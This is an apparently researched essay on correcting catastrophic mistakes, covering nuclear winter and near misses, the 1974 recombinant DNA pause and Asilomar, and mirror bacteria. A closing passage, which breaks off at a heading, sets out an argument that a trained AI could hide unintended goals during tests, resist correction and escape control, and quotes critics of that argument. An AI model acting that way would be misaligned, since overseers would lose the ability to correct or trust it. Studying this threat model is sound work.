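A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of rising hot air pulls in wind from all sides. A nuclear attack on a city does not always cause a firestorm. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area of the fire in Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded some districts from the flash and there was less to burn.

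The effect on the climate depends on how high the smoke rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within about a week. Soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, because there is almost no rain and because the soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries it higher. Winds spread the soot around the northern hemisphere within months and over the southern within about two years.

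Less sunlight then reaches the ground. Land starts to cool within one to three months. The oceans hold far more heat and cool slowly, so the global average temperature reaches its lowest point two to four years after the war. Less water evaporates from a colder surface, so less rain falls. Crops get less light and water, and frosts shorten the growing season.

The National Academies committee compared models of a war that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In these models, the global average temperature falls by about 1.4°C. In one of them, land between 30 and 60 degrees north, where much of the world's grain grows, cools by 1.5 to 5°C in summer.

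More soot causes more cooling, but with diminishing effect, because less sunlight is left to block. Small amounts cool the planet by about 0.27°C per million tonnes. At that rate, 150 million tonnes would cool it by 40°C, but the curve the committee fitted to the models levels off at about 10°C.

### Six wars and their famines

In 1983, Turco, Sagan and their colleagues modelled the climate after a nuclear war using a single column of air, without winds, seasons or an ocean. For wars of several thousand megatons, the model gave land temperatures as low as −15 to −25°C. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts that larger studies later in the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions but still found catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers.

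In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how nuclear war would affect the food supply. They took soot estimates for five possible wars between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia, simulated the resulting weather, and modeled its effects on crops and fisheries.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
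|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

In each of these wars, famine kills many more people than the bombs do, and most of the dead live in countries that took no part. After the largest war, the world's crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories within three to four years.

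Xia and colleagues made some pessimistic assumptions, such as that countries would stop trading food and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. They also made optimistic ones, for instance that survivors would share the remaining food to keep as many people alive as possible. The largest war they modelled is also bigger than a war could easily be today. Russia and the United States each have about 1,700 warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, or about 3,400 in total, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The largest war that the National Academies committee considered plausible involves 2,000 warheads, because the committee expected each side to hold back half its stockpile.

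The figures are based on the world's population in 2010, about 6.7 billion, so even the worst case leaves more than a billion people alive. Such a war would be by far the greatest catastrophe in history, but it probably would not cause human extinction.

### How much soot would rise

Xia and colleagues started from estimates of soot rather than simulating the fires, and their results depend heavily on those estimates. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a fire. They calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons would send only about 0.8 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, with little effect on the climate. Critics, including Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, replied that Reisner's team had modelled a suburb with little to burn and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes.

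A group at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that smoke rising only 2 to 4 kilometres has a negligible effect on the climate, but that hotter fires send more smoke high enough to affect it.

Ross thinks the scientists in the dispute divide largely by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, and those at the weapons laboratories generally doubt it. Edward Teller, who in 1942 had raised the fear of igniting the atmosphere, called Sagan a "propagandizer" and argued that nobody could know what a war would do to the climate. Ross points out that nuclear winter is inconvenient for anyone planning a first strike, because the attacker's own country would starve too. (Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario is the opposite case.) Ross grants that neither side was politically neutral. The motives are worth knowing, but they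 aren't evidence of how high smoke rises, and the Livermore result doesn't fit neatly on either side.

Real fires offer some evidence. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells could damage harvests in South Asia. Very little of it reached the stratosphere, and he later admitted his mistake. The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 did put about a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, very roughly a quarter of what they produced. Sunlight heated the smoke, and some of it rose to about 35 kilometres, much as the theory predicts. But only about 2.5 per cent of that smoke was black carbon, which absorbs sunlight most strongly, while many models of nuclear war assume pure black carbon. Nobody knows what mixture a burning modern city would produce.

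The National Academies committee ran no models of its own, gave no death toll for any of its war scenarios, and left out fallout. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the bombs to the famine, and that the largest gaps in knowledge are about how cities burn and how people would behave. Ross reports that existing studies mostly agree that a large amount of soot would cool the whole world if it rose high enough. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. A famine that kills billions is a serious possibility that nobody can rule out, but the table is not a forecast.

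### How long the cold would last

In the models, the loss of sunlight lasts about 7 to 10 years, and temperatures recover a few years later. In one model of the largest war, the sea surface takes decades to recover and the deep ocean takes hundreds of years. The National Academies committee found no evidence that, with up to 150 million tonnes of soot, spreading snow and ice would keep the Earth cold for decades or centuries.

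The cooling would therefore end much sooner than the ozone layer will recover, and far sooner than the warming from carbon dioxide will end. But people cannot wait ten years for a harvest, and the world's grain stocks would last only a few months. Nobody knows how to remove soot from the stratosphere, so the harm would be irreversible on the timescale that matters to hungry people. Climate models cannot predict whether the survivors could rebuild an industrial society.

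Nuclear winter would also develop more slowly than people tend to think. The war could be over in a day, and the worst cold would come years later. Survivors could use the delay to ration food and plant different crops, but they could not prevent the cold once the cities had caught fire.

### What people learned without a nuclear war

Governments corrected one worldwide harm from nuclear weapons by trial and error. Tests in the open air spread radioactive strontium around the globe. The body treats strontium like calcium, so the strontium passed from grass into milk and then into children's bones. From the late 1950s, volunteers in St Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth, and scientists found that the strontium in them rose with the testing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. France went on testing in the atmosphere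 until 1974 and China until 1980, but the fallout still dropped steeply.

The test ban worked for much the same reasons as the Montreal Protocol. Each test added a small dose of radiation that laboratories could measure, and governments could stop before the total became disastrous. However, a nuclear war would do its harm all at once, and the ban did not stop the arsenals from growing.

Leaders learned about nuclear war mainly from crises that frightened them. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments were close to fighting. A message between them could take half a day to send, decode and translate. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which became known as the hotline.

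False alarms exposed other faults. In November 1979 a training program got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The air force moved such tests to a separate site. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. The public first heard of nuclear winter about five weeks later.

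### What a near miss can teach

People can learn from a near miss, as they do from an error, when it exposes a fault they can repair, as the slow cables and the training program did. Airlines constantly learn this way. But because airlines also have crashes, investigators know roughly how often a given kind of incident turns into a disaster, which nobody knows for nuclear alarms.

Suppose that there have been ten serious near misses and no war. Even if each of them had a 26 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all ten would still be about 5 per cent:

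0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The record is consistent with a very safe system, but it does not quite rule out an extremely dangerous one. Individual events are ambiguous too. Petrov's decision could show that the safeguards worked, or that they failed and it was luck that an unusually sensible man was on duty.

Secrecy further weakens the lessons. American officials did not learn until 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had held short-range nuclear weapons ready for use against an invasion. Few people knew until 2002 that a Soviet submarine near Cuba had carried a nuclear torpedo and that, by one crew member's account, its captain had wanted to fire it. The people who set up the hotline fixed the fault they knew about, which was slow communication between the two governments.

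Near misses also provide evidence only about the causes of war. No false alarm has led to a city being burned, so these incidents can't help researchers estimate how much soot burning cities would produce.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Many people take comfort from the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. It is evidence of safety, but weak evidence. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of 80 years without one is:

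(1 − *p*)⁸⁰

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |

Someone who began by thinking that a yearly chance of nuclear war of 0.1 per cent was as likely as one of 1 per cent should now favour the lower figure by about two to one, because the chance of getting through the past 80 years without war is 92 per cent at the lower figure and 45 per cent at the higher. That shift is small given how much the two figures differ for the future. Over the next 80 years, the lower figure implies an 8 per cent chance of war and the higher a 55 per cent chance. The absence of nuclear war so far is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 5 per cent.

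The real risk has varied over time. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If he was right, those thirteen days carried at least as much risk as 40 years at 1 per cent a year.

Nobody would be left to record a war that killed everyone, so survivors may underestimate the risk of extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same problem in the safety argument for colliders. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out a toy model in which the survivors' overconfidence depends on the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that humanity survives it.

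The problem is milder for a war that leaves survivors, but it doesn't disappear. If one person in five would survive, as in Xia's worst case, and someone looking back should reason as if they were a random survivor, then at a 1 per cent yearly chance of war, about 80 per cent of the people looking back after 80 years would find no war in the record. At 0.1 per cent, about 98 per cent would. A record without war would therefore favour the lower risk by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with about 2 in the ordinary calculation. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason, but even the ordinary calculation offers little reassurance.

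### After New START

Governments have made one large correction without a nuclear war, cutting the world's stock of warheads from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. The knowledge of how to build a bomb can't be erased, but a country can still give up its arsenal, as South Africa did around 1990 by dismantling all of its bombs. Smaller arsenals also limit how many cities could be destroyed if deterrence fails.

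The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. As the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports, inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty was therefore providing much less information about each country's arsenal even before it expired.

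Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which may have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), and Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August. In late September talks on a replacement had still not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

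The 1963 test ban and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons remain in force. A 1996 treaty that would also ban underground tests has never taken effect, and the United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. Washington and Moscow still recognize the need for fast, direct communication, which the slow cables of the Cuban missile crisis made clear. On the day New START expired, they agreed to restore the high-level contact between their armed forces that had lapsed in 2021.

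## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Unlike nuclear weapons, bacteria reproduce, so a strain that escaped from a laboratory could keep spreading after the researchers had stopped work. Biologists have twice called for restraint because of this danger before it had hurt anyone, in 1974 over recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, and fifty years later over mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. They were able to test the danger of recombinant DNA on mice, but fully testing the danger of mirror bacteria would require making them.

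### Harms that multiply

If a bacterium and its descendants divided once a day and none died, there would be about a billion of them after 30 days (2³⁰) and about 10³⁰ after 100 days, close to the number of bacteria on Earth. Real populations never keep growing like this, because they run out of food and other organisms eat or infect them. An escaped organism spreads only if it multiplies faster than it dies. Most laboratory strains would probably die out, because they are adapted to regular food and an environment where nothing eats or infects them.

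If the organism multiplies faster than it dies, the size of the original accident hardly matters. A release of a thousand bacteria is only about ten doublings ahead of a release of one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Governments have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is healing, but an established bacterial population cut by 99.5 per cent would recover after about eight doublings.

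Rabbits in Australia show this on a larger scale. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria released about two dozen of them for hunting, and within about fifty years their descendants had spread over most of the continent. In 1950 the government introduced a virus that at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Numbers rose again as the virus evolved to be milder and the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance, whereas a polluting gas cannot adapt to efforts to remove it.

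Self-replicating harms can sometimes be ended. By 1980 vaccination had eliminated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. But smallpox infects only humans, and its victims are easy to recognise. A bacterium that lived in soil, water and many kinds of animal would be far harder to eliminate, and nobody has ever eliminated one.

### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA that a bacterium copies every time it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that an escaped strain could carry tumour genes from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment.

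He and ten others, including James Watson, then published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have. The other was putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would hold up worthwhile research.

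Time's *Doomsday* found the nearest precedent for the recombinant DNA moratorium in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use. Many biologists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle of matching containment to the estimated risk.

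Berg and colleagues described four levels of risk. For minimal risk, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at the bench. For high risk, they needed air locks, filtered exhaust air, and a shower on the way out. From the moderate level up, they also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". This precaution deals directly with self-replication because it still works if the bacteria escape.

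Some experiments were to wait because no available containment seemed good enough. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues called their first risk estimates intuitive and described the categories as "interim assignments" that might move up or down with experience. Little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, a question they said molecular biologists don't usually study. They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning.

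The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited the most worrying experiments and any deliberate release into the environment. They bound only researchers with federal funding, though most companies chose to follow them.

### Testing the fear on mice

The evidence about ordinary *E. coli* experiments was soon reassuring. Volunteers in British experiments had already swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain, and it had disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign genes was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause epidemics.

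Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then led a direct test of the fear about tumour viruses. They chose polyoma, which causes tumours in mice, because it was safe to work with: it is already common in wild mice and is not known to infect people. It also made the test sensitive, because a tiny dose infects a mouse and a blood test reveals the infection. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the United States had once developed biological weapons.

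In a study published in 1979, the researchers put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. None of the mice became infected when the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA. The viral genes were far less dangerous inside bacteria than in the virus itself.

Critics, including the biologist Barbara Rosenberg, pointed out that when the researchers joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end, some of the injected material did infect mice, though much less readily than ordinary polyoma. Rosenberg considered this a new route for infection. The experiments also used only one virus, one species of bacterium and one species of animal, so extending the results to other experiments required an argument about how infection works.

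The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, before the polyoma results were published. It relaxed them much further over the next few years, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice.

### Two verdicts on the pause

Admirers of Asilomar say that the precautions worked because the scientists could revise them. Most researchers lost about seven months, and those working on tumour viruses lost several years. Despite these delays, diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria by 1982.

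Others consider the exercise needless. Watson soon regretted signing the letter. Fifty years have passed without a disaster, and laboratories followed relaxed rules for more than forty of them. This is good evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA experiments were never very dangerous. That record would be much weaker evidence if laboratories had followed the 1976 rules throughout, since those rules might have prevented a disaster.

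That does not make the pause a mistake. In 1974 nobody had yet fed the bacteria to mice, and a pause of a few months was much easier to undo than an epidemic. The prohibitions on specific experiments are harder to defend because they delayed some of the research that could have shown whether they were necessary.

A more serious criticism is that the meeting was too narrow. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The historian Luis Campos told Stephen Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that technical discussions dominated and that nobody talked about who would be affected. He also said that the scientists started writing guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

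Leaving out weapons mattered because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to make biological weapons with the new genetics, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. Weakened bacteria and air locks protect people from careless scientists, but they don't stop a government from making dangerous bacteria on purpose.

### Left- and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right hands, have the same parts but don't fit the same glove. Chemists call these molecules *chiral*, from the Greek for hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids and their DNA of right-handed units. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes left-handed glucose, which tastes sweet but can't be used as food by the human body.

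A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Somebody would have to make one, because it could not evolve from existing life. Evolution works in small steps, and a cell with only some of its machinery reversed would not function.

Biologists long liked the idea of mirror bacteria. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that early enthusiasts expected mirror organisms to be harmless because they would barely interact with other life. In 1992, when chemists reported the first mirror-image protein, some of their colleagues at Purdue University briefly noted that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack by ordinary organisms, but few people pursued the point. In 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. Ornes reports that John Glass, who builds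 synthetic cells, later reflected that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended. Berg and colleagues had pointed out the same gap in expertise 44 years earlier.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began studying the dangers of mirror cells in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. In 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't reassure him either. A larger group then spent much of 2023 and 2024 trying to refute the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity.

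### What the 2024 paper claimed

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The paper was written by 38 scientists and supported by a 299-page technical report. They thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health.

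They argue that ordinary organisms recognise threats and food largely by molecular shape. Immune cells carry receptors that fit molecules found on bacteria, and the mirror-image molecules on a mirror bacterium would not fit them properly. Bacteria constantly leak into the body through the gut, the lungs and small cuts, and the immune system normally removes them. If it failed to remove mirror bacteria, they might multiply in the blood and tissues until the animal died. They would not need any special ability to infect a particular species, so they might infect a great many.

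Timothy Hand, an immunologist and one of the 38, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps. Before the body makes many antibodies, other cells have to use chiral proteins to detect the invader, take it apart and display the fragments.

Outside the body, mirror bacteria might also escape most of the organisms that kill ordinary bacteria. Adamala and colleagues were much more confident in some of these claims than in others.

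| Claim about mirror bacteria | How sure the paper is | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them | "would be intrinsically resistant" | These viruses reproduce using the cell's machinery, which would be reversed |
| They would evade many immune defences | "likely" | Experiments with mirror proteins, and knowledge of how immune receptors work |
| Predators would not eat or digest them | "may be resistant" | Mostly reasoning from handedness |
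| They would cause lethal infections in many species worldwide | "cannot rule out" | All of the above combined |

The best direct evidence comes from mirror proteins, which immune cells have trouble cutting into fragments and which do not reliably provoke antibodies. But a bacterium is much more complicated than a protein, with thousands of different molecules on and in it, some of which are not chiral.

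Statements to the press have sometimes been stronger than the paper's claims. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and another of the 38, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that mirror organisms would "either completely or almost completely escape immune surveillance". The paper says only that they would probably evade many defences.

A disaster would require several things to go wrong, as with the strangelets that physicists considered before starting their collider. Someone would have to make the bacteria, which would then have to escape, find food, survive and spread. These chances are not independent, because evading viruses, predators and immune systems would all result from the same reversal. Multiplying a small probability for each could therefore give too low a number. Cosmic rays provided a natural test of the collider's risks, but there has been no such test for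 mirror bacteria. If mirror life cannot evolve from ordinary life, we can infer almost nothing from its absence about what it would do.

Adamala and colleagues doubt that containment would be enough. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much like the weakened strains of the 1970s, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it or someone might make a mistake. A contained strain would also show others that mirror bacteria are possible and give them a starting point, and removing the safeguards would be far easier than making the first cell. Nobody could take back that knowledge, even if no bacterium ever escaped. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

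### Food against enemies

The most common objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because most of the world's food has the wrong handedness. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), a preprint, examined this with mathematical models of competing populations. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports the conclusion that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Mirror cells would need a steady supply of mirror-image nutrients or a new way of feeding, according to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*.

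Adamala and colleagues had already answered part of this. Ordinary *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many natural environments, and the insides of animals, contain enough of them for mirror bacteria to grow. *E. coli* can also use a surprising number of wrong-handed amino acids, according to *Microbial Primer*, so its mirror version could presumably use some ordinary ones. But even if mirror bacteria can grow on these foods, they may not compete successfully for them.

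A simple model shows what the competition depends on. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond are holding steady, so that they divide exactly as fast as they die, at a rate *m*. Mirror bacteria can use less of the food, so they divide at only a fraction *f* of that rate. They die at some other rate, *m*′. A few mirror bacteria will increase only if they divide faster than they die:

*f* × *m* > *m*′

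If mirror bacteria divide half as fast as ordinary bacteria, they have to die less than half as fast to outcompete them. If both die at the same rate, the mirror bacteria always lose. Defenders of the 2024 warning point out that many of the preprint's main models give both kinds of bacteria the same death rate. Those models rule out an invasion because they leave out the lower death rate that mirror bacteria are supposed to have.

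In the surface ocean, viruses and microscopic grazers each cause very roughly half of all bacterial deaths. A mirror bacterium that escaped only the viruses would have to divide more than half as fast as its competitors to persist, which could be difficult on a poor diet. One that also escaped the grazers could survive on very little food. The outcome may therefore depend on whether mirror bacteria would escape the grazers, which is one of the less certain points in the 2024 paper. Some grazers swallow almost anything of the right size, and nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would survive inside them.

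None of this has much bearing on infection, because blood and healthy tissue contain few bacteria to compete with. A mirror bacterium could be outcompeted in every pond and still kill an animal it infected. If it were outcompeted outside its hosts, though, it would have trouble spreading from one animal to the next, and the harm might stay local.

Some scientists also doubt that immune systems would fail to detect mirror cells. Certain sugar chains occur in both forms, even on germs, and the immune system can recognise both. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. In Zhu (2025), he objected to the sudden calls for "hard limits on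 basic research and funding".

People on both sides have interests in the matter. Zhu's laboratory could lose work if governments restrict mirror molecules. The campaign against mirror life depends partly on money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which looks for catastrophic risks. But several of the 38 were arguing against their own research. Kate Adamala had shared a National Science Foundation grant to explore the technology, and McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* also mentions authors with funding to work towards mirror cells. Self-interest doesn't easily explain their change of mind, though the change doesn't show that they are right.

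### Drawing a line

Most of the argument since 2024 has been about how much research to stop. In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting, and many signed a statement against creating mirror life. That September, the US National Academies held a two-day workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that some of the 38 had helped found. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that participants saw few risks in mirror molecules but had varied views about mirror cells. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

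Participants at the workshop discussed the *ribosome*, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for drugs, which would last longer because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. It would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. Adamala wants research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome. Even Ellington, who doubts the danger, suggested at the workshop that it might be a red line. Zhu thinks the medical benefits are worth pursuing and that a mirror ribosome would still be very far from a living cell.

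Official responses have mostly favoured caution. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders will not fund research that would lead to such cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks. The encyclopaedia article *Mirror-image life* reports that a British government roundtable recommended preventing the development of mirror organisms that can replicate, while Germany's biosafety commission asked for a broad debate and wanted applied research on mirror molecules to continue.

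These recommendations and funding decisions do not bind a laboratory with its own money. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that prevention must include China, and that secrecy would be impractical and destabilising because the materials and skills are spread around the world. This is at least a more realistic starting point than that of Asilomar, where weapons were not on the agenda. It also helps that there is little to gain from mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them, whereas recombinant DNA had obvious uses and no substitute.

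### What a small test could settle

Rowe and Martin could reproduce the feared event almost exactly, by putting the viral genes into bacteria and the bacteria into mice. If the bacteria had infected the mice, the NIH would have had good reason to keep its rules. Any mice that escaped would have carried a virus that wild mice already had. The experiment could not show what would happen with other genes, in factory-sized tanks, or if someone tried to cause an epidemic, but researchers could study many of those cases one at a time.

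Researchers can also investigate some questions about mirror bacteria safely. Mirror-image molecules behave alike for practical purposes when everything around them is mirrored too, so an ordinary bacterium living only on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images grows as its mirror version would. Ecologists could test how well such bacteria do in soil, water and the gut without making anything new. Similarly, a mirror copy of an immune protein should react to an ordinary bacterium as the ordinary protein would react to a mirror one. Participants in the National Academies workshop also suggested testing mirror components in animals or small clusters of cultured tissue to see how fast the immune system responds and whether repeated exposure changes the response.

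Researchers can also work on detection in advance. In *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, chemists at Strathclyde and Durham have proposed adding fluorescent dyes to a sample and measuring which way the emitted light twists. They have not run any tests yet, but Nield explains in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that they can begin with ordinary cells, whose signal should be the reverse of a mirror cell's.

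Such tests could considerably weaken the case for a ban. If immune cells responded strongly to a range of mirror components, or if bacteria restricted to such food nearly always starved, the worst outcome would be much less likely. The opposite results would strengthen the warning but not prove it, because a whole organism might have weaknesses that its parts do not reveal.

No test on components can show how a living mirror bacterium would evolve over years in thousands of different environments. Even if a real one died in every sealed tank, that would settle the question only for that strain. *Microbial Primer* predicts that the first mirror microbes will be fragile, but suggests that others could overcome this fairly easily. The polyoma researchers did not have this problem, because they were adding a few genes to a bacterium that people had always lived with.

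## Artificial intelligence

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what the disaster would be, whereas biologists who disagree about mirror bacteria agree on that much. Some AI researchers expect a sudden and permanent loss of control over a very capable system. Others expect people to lose influence gradually, but just as permanently. Still others expect AI to spread over several decades, as electricity did, with plenty of time to correct its harms.

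Most of the argument is about large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text, and *agents*, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. A model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Engineers cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Researchers call a model *aligned* if it does what its developers and users intend, and *misaligned* if it doesn't.

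### One chance to get it right

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argue that the loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly every mental task, would be sudden and final. They argue that training rewards good behaviour, but that many different goals can produce that behaviour during training. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. A trained system might similarly pursue a goal that matched its developers' wishes only under training conditions. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach with more resources and harder to reach once it is switched off, so a capable enough system would tend to prevent people from correcting it.

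On this account, trial and error fails because developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to escape their control, but they need it to behave well once it is strong enough to escape. Good behaviour in the tests doesn't show that it will, because a system with no chance of escaping would gain nothing by trying. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot fetch back for repairs. Space agencies have lost many probes and built better ones afterwards, but on this view nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence to try again.

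A superintelligence could foresee an attempt to correct it and block the attempt beforehand, which would make the harm irreversible however slowly it developed. Coal, CFCs and nuclear weapons don't pose this problem. Soot and carbon dioxide, for example, do not react to people's efforts to remove them. Australia's rabbits did adapt to efforts to control them, but only through years of natural selection.

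Like Bostrom's, the inference is nearly a tautology, since people can't correct a system that can stop them from correcting it. The premises are easier to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that whether power is useful to a system depends on the system and the constraints around it, so a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. They also think that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, criticizes most accounts of extinction by AI for being vague and not explaining step by step how present systems could become so dangerous.

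The most doubtful premise is probably that AI systems will go straight from being too weak to resist to being too strong to stop. If there were a long period in between, developers would see clumsy attempts at resistance and could learn from them. That would help only if the lessons still applied to systems that were better at resisting.

### Losing influence by degrees

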